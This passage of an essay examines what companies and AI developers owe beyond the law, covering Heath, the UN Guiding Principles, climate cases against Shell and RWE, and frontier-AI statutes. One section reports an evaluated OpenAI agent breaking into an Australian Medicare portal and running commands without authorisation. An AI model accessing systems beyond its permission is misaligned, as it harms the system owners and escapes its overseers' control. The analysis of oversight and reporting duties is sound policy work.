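The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath derives duties beyond the law from the reason for letting companies pursue profit. According to Rauterberg (2016), he accepts much of the view that managers should serve shareholders but criticises how people apply it. Heath thinks that we let companies pursue profit because competition normally makes markets efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. This justification does not cover profits that a company makes by exploiting a market failure, such as when it can impose costs on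 others without paying for them.

Suppose the company in A saves 2 million dollars a year by leaving out a filter, and its waste costs 5 million to farmers in B. Together, the company and the farmers are 3 million worse off. A good regulator would require the filter, but real regulators cannot foresee or police every case like this. Heath therefore argues that companies should not exploit gaps that good regulation would close.

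A review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, his 2014 book, lists the duties he derives from this idea. Companies should minimise the costs they impose on others and reduce inequalities in information, for example by telling buyers about defects. They should also not oppose regulation that corrects market imperfections. Under this last duty, the company in A should not lobby against a sound containment rule merely because its rival in B does not have to follow it.

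Whether the company must install the filter then depends on what counts as good regulation. A regulator who cared only about A would let the company leave it out, since the farmers are in B. But their losses matter for efficiency wherever they live, so in applying Heath's test we should imagine a regulator who considers everyone affected. The company has this duty even if no state has such a regulator.

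The efficient choice can still be wrong. If the filter cost 5 million and prevented only 2 million of damage, leaving it out might be efficient even if the farmers got no compensation. Endörfer and Larue argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath's approach does not rule out significant harms even under perfect competition. They add that in real markets it is too demanding if companies must achieve efficiency, and not demanding enough if they can give up on that goal. The farmers mainly object that the company is poisoning their river, and they would object even if this were efficient.

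### The UN Guiding Principles

Under Principle 11 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), businesses should avoid infringing other people's human rights and should address any harm to those rights in which they are involved. According to the official commentary, this responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws", and companies have it even if states neglect their own obligations. If a country repealed its safety statutes, a company there would still have a responsibility under the Principles to respect the right to life of people in other countries.

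The American political scientist John Ruggie drafted the principles for the UN, and its Human Rights Council endorsed them, but they are not a treaty. An earlier UN draft would have given companies direct human rights obligations, but governments did not adopt it. Ruggie therefore wrote of a state "duty" to protect human rights and a corporate "responsibility" to respect them. He chose "responsibility" partly because international human rights law did not generally bind companies directly.

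To meet this responsibility, a company should look for ways its work could harm people, consult those people, act on what it learns and help repair any damage it causes. If local law conflicts with human rights, the company should honour those rights as far as it can. So the company in A should find out who lives downwind of its reactor, even if its licence does not mention them.

Ruggie based this responsibility on social expectations. He wrote in 2008 that governments determine what a company must do to comply with the law, but that society expects more. A company that ignores those expectations may lose its "social licence to operate" as customers, workers and investors turn against it. This approach was practical because governments and businesses could agree that people expect companies to respect human rights without agreeing on a philosophical theory of those rights.

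Critics including the business ethicists Denis Arnold and Wesley Cragg argued that the responsibility needs a moral basis, because expectations can be mistaken and can change. If people in A expected cheap electricity and did not care what happened in B, a company whose responsibility came only from their expectations would owe the villagers nothing. The repeal argument also applies here, since the villagers would be in just as much danger if everyone stopped expecting the company to be careful.

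It also matters whose expectations count. The law professor Larry Backer (2007) suggested that investors' expectations can begin to substitute for legislation, but acknowledged the objection that investors are only part of the community a company affects. The villagers may own no shares, and people born in 200 years cannot boycott a company today. Ruggie could answer that the relevant expectations are those that governments endorsed at the UN. These are less narrow, but governments presumably endorsed them because they thought people already had rights that companies should respect. Social expectations are some evidence of a duty and often a motive for fulfilling it, but the critics better explain why the duty exists.

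### Milieudefensie v Shell

The Guiding Principles do not bind companies as law, but a Dutch court relied on them in a case against the oil company Shell. The environmental group Milieudefensie and others sued Shell under an article of the Dutch Civil Code that makes it unlawful to act against "what is generally accepted according to unwritten law" (Kampourakis 2021, *The Power of Open Norms*).

The Hague District Court (2021) ordered Shell to reduce its group's carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce these. European rules already limited some of Shell's emissions. According to *Business and human rights implications of climate change litigation*, the ruling was the first to require a private company to make specific cuts beyond those required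 by regulation.

The claimants could not enforce human rights treaties directly against Shell, but the court used human rights and the Guiding Principles to interpret the unwritten standard of care. University of Eastern Finland's *Friends of the Earth Netherlands v Royal Dutch Shell* emphasises the court's finding that companies must respect human rights whatever states do. Clifford Chance's *Climate Change, Human Rights and Corporate Duties* (2021) points out that the judges also thought it irrelevant whether Shell had committed itself to the principles.

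The court based this duty on the interests of current and future residents of the Netherlands. It rejected the charity ActionAid's claim as inadmissible because ActionAid did not sufficiently represent Dutch residents. A farmer in Bangladesh would benefit if Shell's emissions fell, but the court did not find that Shell owed him that reduction.

In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order. But it held that all companies, especially those like Shell whose products have contributed to climate change, must reduce their emissions to help limit warming, according to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024). In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert highlights corporate climate responsibility and limits of litigation* (2024), an expert says that this duty goes beyond existing European and Dutch legislation.

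TRT World's *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell* reports why the judges still refused to order a cut in emissions. Climate scientists did not agree on a percentage cut for an individual company. Shell already had targets in line with Milieudefensie's demands for emissions from its own operations and the energy it bought. An order covering customers' emissions would be ineffective, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, and other companies would take over that trade.

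The lack of an agreed percentage leaves unclear how much the duty requires, but it doesn't show that there is no duty. The point about other companies is a good reason not to make an order that would achieve nothing, but it is a poor moral excuse. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells poison to a murderer does wrong even if the shop next door would have sold it. Nollkaemper's *Lessons of a Landmark Lost* similarly warns against reading the judgment as an authoritative finding that companies have no obligation to reduce emissions.

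Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) says it argued there that the law allows a court to impose a specific percentage on Shell. Shell (2026) maintains that the group's demand "has no basis in law". The case was still pending on 13 October, when the campaigner John Donovan wrote about it in *Big Oil on Trial* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027, after an opinion from the court's Advocate General.

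Even if Milieudefensie wins, the legal obligation will come from Dutch law, and the Dutch parliament could amend the Civil Code. The relevant article is unusual because it requires judges to apply standards that no legislature has written down. A company in the Netherlands can therefore comply with every specific regulation and still act unlawfully.

A Paris court has since ruled against another oil company, holding on 25 June 2026 that TotalEnergies must account for emissions from its customers' use of its oil and gas (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). But the claimants relied on a 2017 French statute that requires large companies to plan how they will prevent serious harm. The ruling is therefore a weaker test of what companies owe when no statute addresses the danger.

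### Lliuya v RWE

The Dutch judgments protected people abroad only indirectly, but in a German case a Peruvian sought protection for himself. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, below a lake that melting glaciers have enlarged. He feared that ice or rock could fall into the lake and flood the town. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, which had no power stations in Peru but had produced an estimated 0.47 per cent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He asked RWE to pay the same share, about 17,000 euros, of the cost of protecting the town.

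His claim relied on an ordinary rule of German law that lets owners demand an end to interference with their property. In 2017 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm allowed the case to proceed to the evidence, reasoning that even people who act lawfully may be liable for damage to someone else's property. RWE therefore could not win just by showing that it had permits.

According to *De doorwerking van internationaal recht in klimaatzaken tegen bedrijven*, a Dutch article on climate cases against companies, the court fully accepted in May 2025 that a large emitter could in principle be liable for climate damage in proportion to its share of emissions. The judges also held that the distance between Germany and Peru did not defeat the claim. If a threat was serious enough, an emitter might have to contribute to preventive measures before any damage occurred.

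Lliuya nevertheless lost because the court did not think his own house was in enough danger. It put the chance of a flood reaching the house within 30 years at about 1 per cent and found that the water would probably be too shallow to do serious damage. Critics cited in the Dutch article object that this estimate left out the cumulative effects of climate change.

A similar test could make it hard for people in B to sue the company in A before an accident. A 1 per cent chance over 30 years is roughly 1 in 3,000 each year. A's safety limit allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major leak each year, so even a reactor 30 times as dangerous as the limit allows would be no more likely to leak than the flood was to reach Lliuya's house. A court might accept a smaller probability for fallout, which is far deadlier than a few centimetres of water. But a claim in property law usually depends on how seriously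 an activity threatens a particular owner. Ten million people who each face a one-in-a-million risk of death may all fail that test, although about ten of them will die.

### Managers without a mandate

If companies owe more than the law specifies, their managers have to decide what else they owe. Friedman thought this would make an executive "legislator, executive and jurist" at once. The executive would decide whom to tax, by how much and for what purpose, without having been elected. Friedman suspected that people who ask companies to pursue social goals have failed to persuade a majority of citizens. He also doubted that executives know how to achieve such goals, since running a company does not make someone an expert on, for example, inflation. Shell similarly objects to giving judges this role, saying that Milieudefensie is in effect asking the courts to design climate policy.

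The objection has force when managers spend company money on causes they like. If the managers in A gave a tenth of the company's revenue to foreign hospitals, shareholders could reasonably ask who had authorised them. But managers who decline to build a dangerous reactor near B's villages leave the villagers as they were, so they are not governing them. They would need some authority to build it, because that would impose a danger on people who never chose them.

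Friedman's own principles support this reply. In his ideal free market, no individual can coerce another, and people cooperate only if they benefit. The villagers have not agreed to breathe fallout in exchange for any benefit. If a company that spends shareholders' money on a social goal is in effect taxing them, then a company that saves money by exposing the villagers to fallout is in effect taxing the villagers.

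Friedman accepted that markets cannot settle everything, so he could answer that governments should deal with such dangers. But the villagers have no vote in A. The managers also would not be defying A's voters by refusing to build, since a licence permits the company to run a reactor but does not normally require it to.

The shareholders cannot solve the problem by telling the managers to go ahead. An agent's authority comes from the people he represents, and they cannot authorise him to do what they have no right to do themselves. A client, for example, cannot authorise his lawyer to threaten a witness. If the shareholders may not endanger the villagers, they have no claim to the extra profit the managers could make by endangering them.

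Managers can also impose their political views by continuing a dangerous activity. Some Dow Chemical shareholders wanted a vote on restricting sales of napalm for use against people, but management kept the proposal off the ballot. In a 1970 judgment, an American appeals court noted that Dow's managers had defended making napalm on political and moral grounds, despite the damage to its business. Chicago Booth's *Modern Man and His Corporations* repeats the judgment's phrase about management's "patently illegitimate claim of power" to run companies according to its own moral or political preferences.

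The company cannot settle every safety question by declining to impose a risk, however. If it closes an existing reactor, hospitals in A may lose power. If it keeps the reactor running, someone has to decide whether to accept a one in a hundred thousand chance of a leak or spend more to reduce it to one in a million. Managers who make that choice are weighing some people's interests against others', much as legislators do, which makes Friedman's worry that managers lack a mandate more serious.

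This is a reason for managers not to decide alone, but it does not justify treating A's limit as final. The Guiding Principles ask companies to consult the people they may harm. The managers could show the villagers their risk estimates, let independent engineers check them, and ask both governments to agree on a limit. They cannot consult the people who will live above the waste in 200 years, so they will have to judge those people's interests themselves, whichever design they choose.

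## What does the law require of AI developers, and who can enforce it?

Like the reactor's managers, the managers of an AI company decide how much danger to impose on people who never chose them. Legislators have started to make some of these decisions. As of December 2026, the European Union (EU) and California have laws in force on the safety of the most capable AI models. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws whose main duties begin in 2027 and 2028.

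### The four statutes

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It imposes stricter duties on providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The three American laws apply to the largest models, called frontier models. California's SB 53 defines these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. All three laws impose many of their duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

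These laws apply even to developers based abroad. The AI Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the American laws cover any developer whose models are available to users in the three states, in effect every major frontier developer in the world.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
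|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages, 2027 and 2028 |
| Who is bound | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties if there is systemic risk | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Main duties | Document the model; for systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit |
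| Who receives incident reports | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours |
| Who may enforce | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General, and a new state office for some duties | Attorney General |
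| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Does harm abroad count? | Mainly if it also affects the EU | Yes, in defining catastrophic risk | Apparently, if the model has a link to New York | Apparently, as in California |
| Do later generations count? | No separate protection | No separate protection | No separate protection | No separate protection |

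Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers do. Large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). California also collects summaries of internal risks, but they are confidential.

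The EU's penalties can be much larger than the states'. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Amendments reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York also cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a developer will pay at most $1 million instead of $10 million the first time, and $3 million instead of $30 million after that. Stone's complaint that fines are usually too small to change a company's behaviour seems to apply to all three states, although a lawsuit could also damage a developer's reputation.

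Victims cannot enforce any of these duties by suing for the penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws. California's SB 53 does not, but only the state's Attorney General may seek its civil penalties, and Wilson Sonsini identifies employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers as the only group with a private claim. Someone who lost money might try to base a claim under California's unfair competition law on a violation of SB 53, but that might not succeed. In the EU, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, but the Commission decides whether to act.

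### Which victims count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition does not require the victims to live in California. If a model helped someone release a nerve agent in Sydney, deaths in Australia would count toward the threshold.

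But counting foreign victims does not create a duty to them. Their deaths help establish that the developer faced a catastrophic risk, which affects what it must report to California. If it fails to report, the Attorney General may sue for a penalty, but none of that money goes to the injured or the bereaved. The Australians cannot vote for the Attorney General and have no right to make him sue.

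The AI Act focuses more on risks within the EU. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, and providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". A model that could disable hospitals in Kenya could probably disable them in Portugal too, so these duties would often protect Kenyans as well. If the danger came from something specific to Kenya's hospitals, it would be much less clear that providers had to address it.

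Future people benefit in the same indirect way. SB 53's definition does not require the victims to be alive when the developer trains the model, so a prosecutor could in principle count 60 people whom a slow poison injures decades later. The non-identity problem would not matter much, because the statute's test is whether they were injured, not whether they would otherwise have existed. But the definition covers only deaths, injuries and property damage. In a disaster that killed everyone, it would not count the loss of all later generations, which Parfit thought was the worst part.

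### A developer's own framework as law

SB 53 leaves most of the details of safety to the developers. Each large developer must write a safety framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, reduces them and makes sure its staff follow the framework. The developer must publish the framework on its website, review it every year and comply with it. The law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model or specify which tests a model must pass.

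The last requirement makes a developer's own commitments legally binding. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to have outside experts test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. No California statute requires such a test, but if the developer skips it to release a model before a rival does, it violates SB 53, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Falsely claiming to have followed the framework is a separate violation. According to PolicyRisk's summary, there is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake about compliance need not lead to a penalty.

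SB 53 still lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer that removed the outside test before releasing its model, and explained why, would probably comply, as long as the framework still covered the required subjects. Under a law like this, the company in country A could not secretly abandon its second containment wall, but it could openly repeal its own rule requiring one.

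The law may also discourage developers from promising much. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so a company that worries about penalties might replace "outside experts will test every model" with "we will seek outside input where appropriate". Publishing the frameworks encourages developers to promise more, because customers and journalists can compare them and criticise a weak one. It is hard to know in advance which effect will be stronger.

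Illinois also penalizes developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains, and requires an outside auditor to check whether they comply. The audit makes violations harder to conceal, though it does not by itself strengthen a weak framework. Developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, which people in other countries will also be able to read.

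### Broken promises as deception

American consumer law already made some public promises enforceable before these statutes existed. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has to show three things:

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
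2. The consumers it was likely to mislead were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they chose or did.

The FTC has used this law against companies that broke their privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public. Facebook settled by accepting an order about its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order. No law had required Facebook to make its original promises, but once users relied on them in deciding what to share, breaking them could be deception.

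Breaking a safety promise can also be deceptive. If a developer advertises that it never releases a model without certain tests, and a hospital buys the model partly for that reason, skipping the tests misleads the hospital. The FTC presumes that express claims, and claims about safety, are material. The case is weaker if the promise is a vague aspiration, or if the company meant it at the time and later withdrew it publicly, because deception law punishes misleading others rather than breaking a promise in itself.

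Another weakness is that the FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty the first time a company violates section 5 by deceiving people, which is why Facebook's large payment came only after it broke an order. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Some state consumer laws allow private lawsuits, but California normally requires the person suing to have lost money or property.

An older California case shows how these laws treat outsiders. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes, and Nike publicly defended its record. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, claiming that some of Nike's statements were false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that the statements could count as commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is misleading, and the parties later settled. The suit concerned the alleged deception of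 shoppers in California, although the people allegedly mistreated in the factories were workers in Asia. If Nike had said nothing about the factories, Kasky would have had no case, and the workers would have been no better off.

Federal law extends somewhat further. Since 2006, the FTC has been able to act against deception in foreign commerce if important conduct takes place in the United States, and it can seek compensation for foreign victims. An Australian customer misled by a Californian developer could therefore benefit. But an Australian who had never used the product or been told anything by the developer would have no complaint about deception, even if the developer had put him in great danger.

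### Can Washington displace the state laws?

Congress could override the state laws with a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. But a president cannot repeal a state statute. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act barely a week after the order, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

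*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the act's final version on 27 March 2026. Illinois enacted its law that summer. By October 2026 neither Congress nor a court had displaced any of the three state laws. A comparison by the law firm DLA Piper (2026) mentions a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee the independent organisations that would audit large developers. Such a federal law might be stronger than the state laws or might replace them with something weaker. According to Davis Polk, New York's new state office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents.

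If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, large developers in the United States would no longer have a legal duty to follow their own safety frameworks, even though their models would be just as dangerous. Deception law would probably still apply to what the companies had told their customers, and the AI Act would still apply to models they sold in Europe.

### Companies that name humanity as beneficiary

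Two leading developers have tried to build an obligation to outsiders into their corporate structure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The directors therefore have a good answer to Friedman, at least in law, because investors bought their shares knowing that profit was not the only aim.

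Under Delaware law, however, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders may sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they normally need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 per cent. A villager in B whom Anthropic's product endangered would therefore have to find investors willing to sue for a purpose that might reduce their own profits.

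Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make up for this. It holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors and, over time, a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose directors who take the purpose seriously, so outsiders do not have to rely entirely on lawsuits. But the trustees answer to few people. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who worked on the arrangement, wrote in 2023 that the company itself and sufficiently large groups of long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

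OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit and later adopted the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It also created a business to raise money from investors, which it turned into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent in the corporation and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors.

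The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charitable assets in their states, could have made this restructuring difficult. Both agreed not to oppose it in return for conditions. When deciding questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the Foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. These conditions are stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh the public benefit against profit.

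The two attorneys general can enforce the agreements and the Foundation's charitable purpose. Members of the public generally can't, because otherwise a charity that serves everyone would have to defend itself against anyone who disliked its decisions. This rule is sensible in most cases, but here it leaves two officials to represent all of humanity. Only voters in two American states can remove them, so neither has any special reason to please people in Australia or people who will live 200 years from now.

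Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued to enforce its original purpose, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for private gain. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. In May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so OpenAI won. The verdict did not establish whether OpenAI had been faithful to its mission. Musk's donations gave him a basis for complaint, which most of the mission's intended beneficiaries lack.

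### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia in June 2026 tested what these laws do for people abroad. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Then, early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

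The agent had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or deleted anything. The direct damage was therefore minor, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said. But nobody in Australia knew about the incident, and OpenAI's staff recorded it only by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past runs.

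Another 29 days passed before the company told anyone in the Australian government. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness and take the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. A briefing for the responsible minister had described the breach as low in impact and without regulatory implications. The Australian government was slow too, but in August it did not yet know about the breach.

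### Did OpenAI have a legal duty to tell Australia?

SB 53 was the most obvious candidate, since it was in force and OpenAI is based in California. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If breaking into a statistics portal was such an incident, and OpenAI had discovered it by 12 August, the deadline was no later than 27 August. But SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in probably meets neither test. Late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

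Even if the breach had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have reported it to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the Australian government. The law exempts these reports from California's public records act, according to the summary on CalMatters, and does not require the office to warn a foreign government. The laws of New York and Illinois would have allowed only 72 hours to report it, but New York's had not taken effect, and it defines incidents similarly, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The EU's AI Act largely excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and the breach probably caused none of the harms that make an incident serious under that act.

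Australian law also seems to have had no reporting rule for a company that discovers its own software has broken into someone else's computer. The Privacy Act requires organisations to report certain breaches of personal information that they hold, but OpenAI did not hold Medicare's data and had found no sign that its agent had opened personal information. Australia's rules on critical infrastructure require the people who run a system to report attacks on it, so if those rules applied at all, they would have required the victim, not OpenAI, to report.

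So no law clearly required OpenAI to notify Australia. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents is currently voluntary. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry the company had been trying to find a standard for "our voluntary actions".

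But Kwon also said that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If he was right, as seems likely, the company had a duty to Australia that no statute had created. Similarly, a driver who hits a parked car when nobody else is there to see it ought to leave a note. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

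It is unclear whether the breach itself was a crime. Australian law prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the incident raised questions about whether anyone had broken it, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. These offences usually depend on what a person knew and intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian Federal Police said in November they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* claims that the agent broke no current law, but no court has decided this, and Albanese did not answer directly when asked.

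### What the Australian inquiry recommended

One of the two bodies that examined the incident was a parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August. On 12 October it wrote to the prime minister that the breach, and the months it took to come to light, showed the need for robust safeguards. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

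The committee's final report in November made 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents, active monitoring of risks and independent audits. Evaluators would have much the same access to a developer's systems as its employees. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), companies that train their models elsewhere could satisfy the requirements through safety institutes in other countries. This would be important because the agent that broke into the portal belonged to an American company.

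Government agencies also conducted a rapid review. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Such an offence would avoid the difficulty about intention, because prosecutors could rely on what the company neglected to do.

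Albanese said reporting would become mandatory, and the government plans a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, but none of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the published recommendations set no reporting rule or start date, and the government does not expect to introduce its legislation until 2027. If another agent broke into a similar portal this month, its developer would probably still be free to decide whether to tell anyone.

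OpenAI has changed its practice in the meantime. Kwon said it now notifies the people affected even before it fully understands what happened, and in October it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, which is faster than New York or Illinois will require. But OpenAI has reasons to behave well while a parliament is deciding how to regulate it, and these may weaken once the attention passes.

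A less obvious problem with a reporting law is that a company can report only what it knows. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back and looked. If every discovery led to a fine, a company would have a reason to look less carefully, and one that never searched its records would have nothing to report. The committee therefore recommended that regulators not use certain information from compulsory reports to impose penalties, although they could still investigate independently. This protection makes honest reporting less risky, but it does not reward a company for searching. To make companies search, the law would have to require developers to monitor their agents, wherever in the world those agents operate.

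## What obligation does a voluntary safety commitment create, and has it held?

AI companies sometimes announce what they will do where the law leaves them free to choose, as Australian law still does on reporting. On 29 September 2026, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page White House accord with President Trump. It sets no penalties, but Trump told reporters it was "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

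Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, under which each company will have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from breaking into technical systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
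4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signers add that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", but that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not it is required.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. On 3 December the companies and the White House set the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by the end of January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then too. It is therefore too early to judge whether they have kept the accord.

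A document might morally bind the companies because they made a promise, because other people rely on what they said, or because they were acknowledging a duty they already had, but Trump cannot make it morally binding just by saying it is.

### The accord as a promise

Unlike the duty not to harm others, the duty to keep a promise is owed only to those who received the promise (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Promises*, 2008). Hume found it mysterious that a form of words could create a duty, and concluded that promises depend on a social convention. Scanlon's *Promising* (1998) contrasts this approach with the view that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

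Scanlon's own theory is of the second kind. According to his Principle F, one person, A, must do something for another, B, if the following are all true:

1. A intentionally leads B to expect that A will do it unless B agrees otherwise.
2. A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
3. A acts in order to give B this assurance, and has good reason to think he has succeeded.
4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
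5. A intends B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and intention.

A person who makes a promise has to keep it unless the person he promised releases him or he has some special justification. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) uses Scanlon's story of a man with a guilty secret to show how strong this principle is. The man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have behaved the same way if you had refused, so he loses nothing by relying on you, but you still wrong him if you promise and then tell it.

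Mark Zuckerberg came close to stating the third condition when he explained the accord. He said the companies wanted to give "the American people and our customers confidence" that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). An American who followed the news, or a hospital that buys one of the models, can therefore plausibly claim to have received a promise. But suppose an AI agent disables a hospital in Kenya where a nurse has never heard of the accord. The fourth and sixth conditions fail for her because she knew nothing about the companies' intentions. They also fail for anyone born a century from now.

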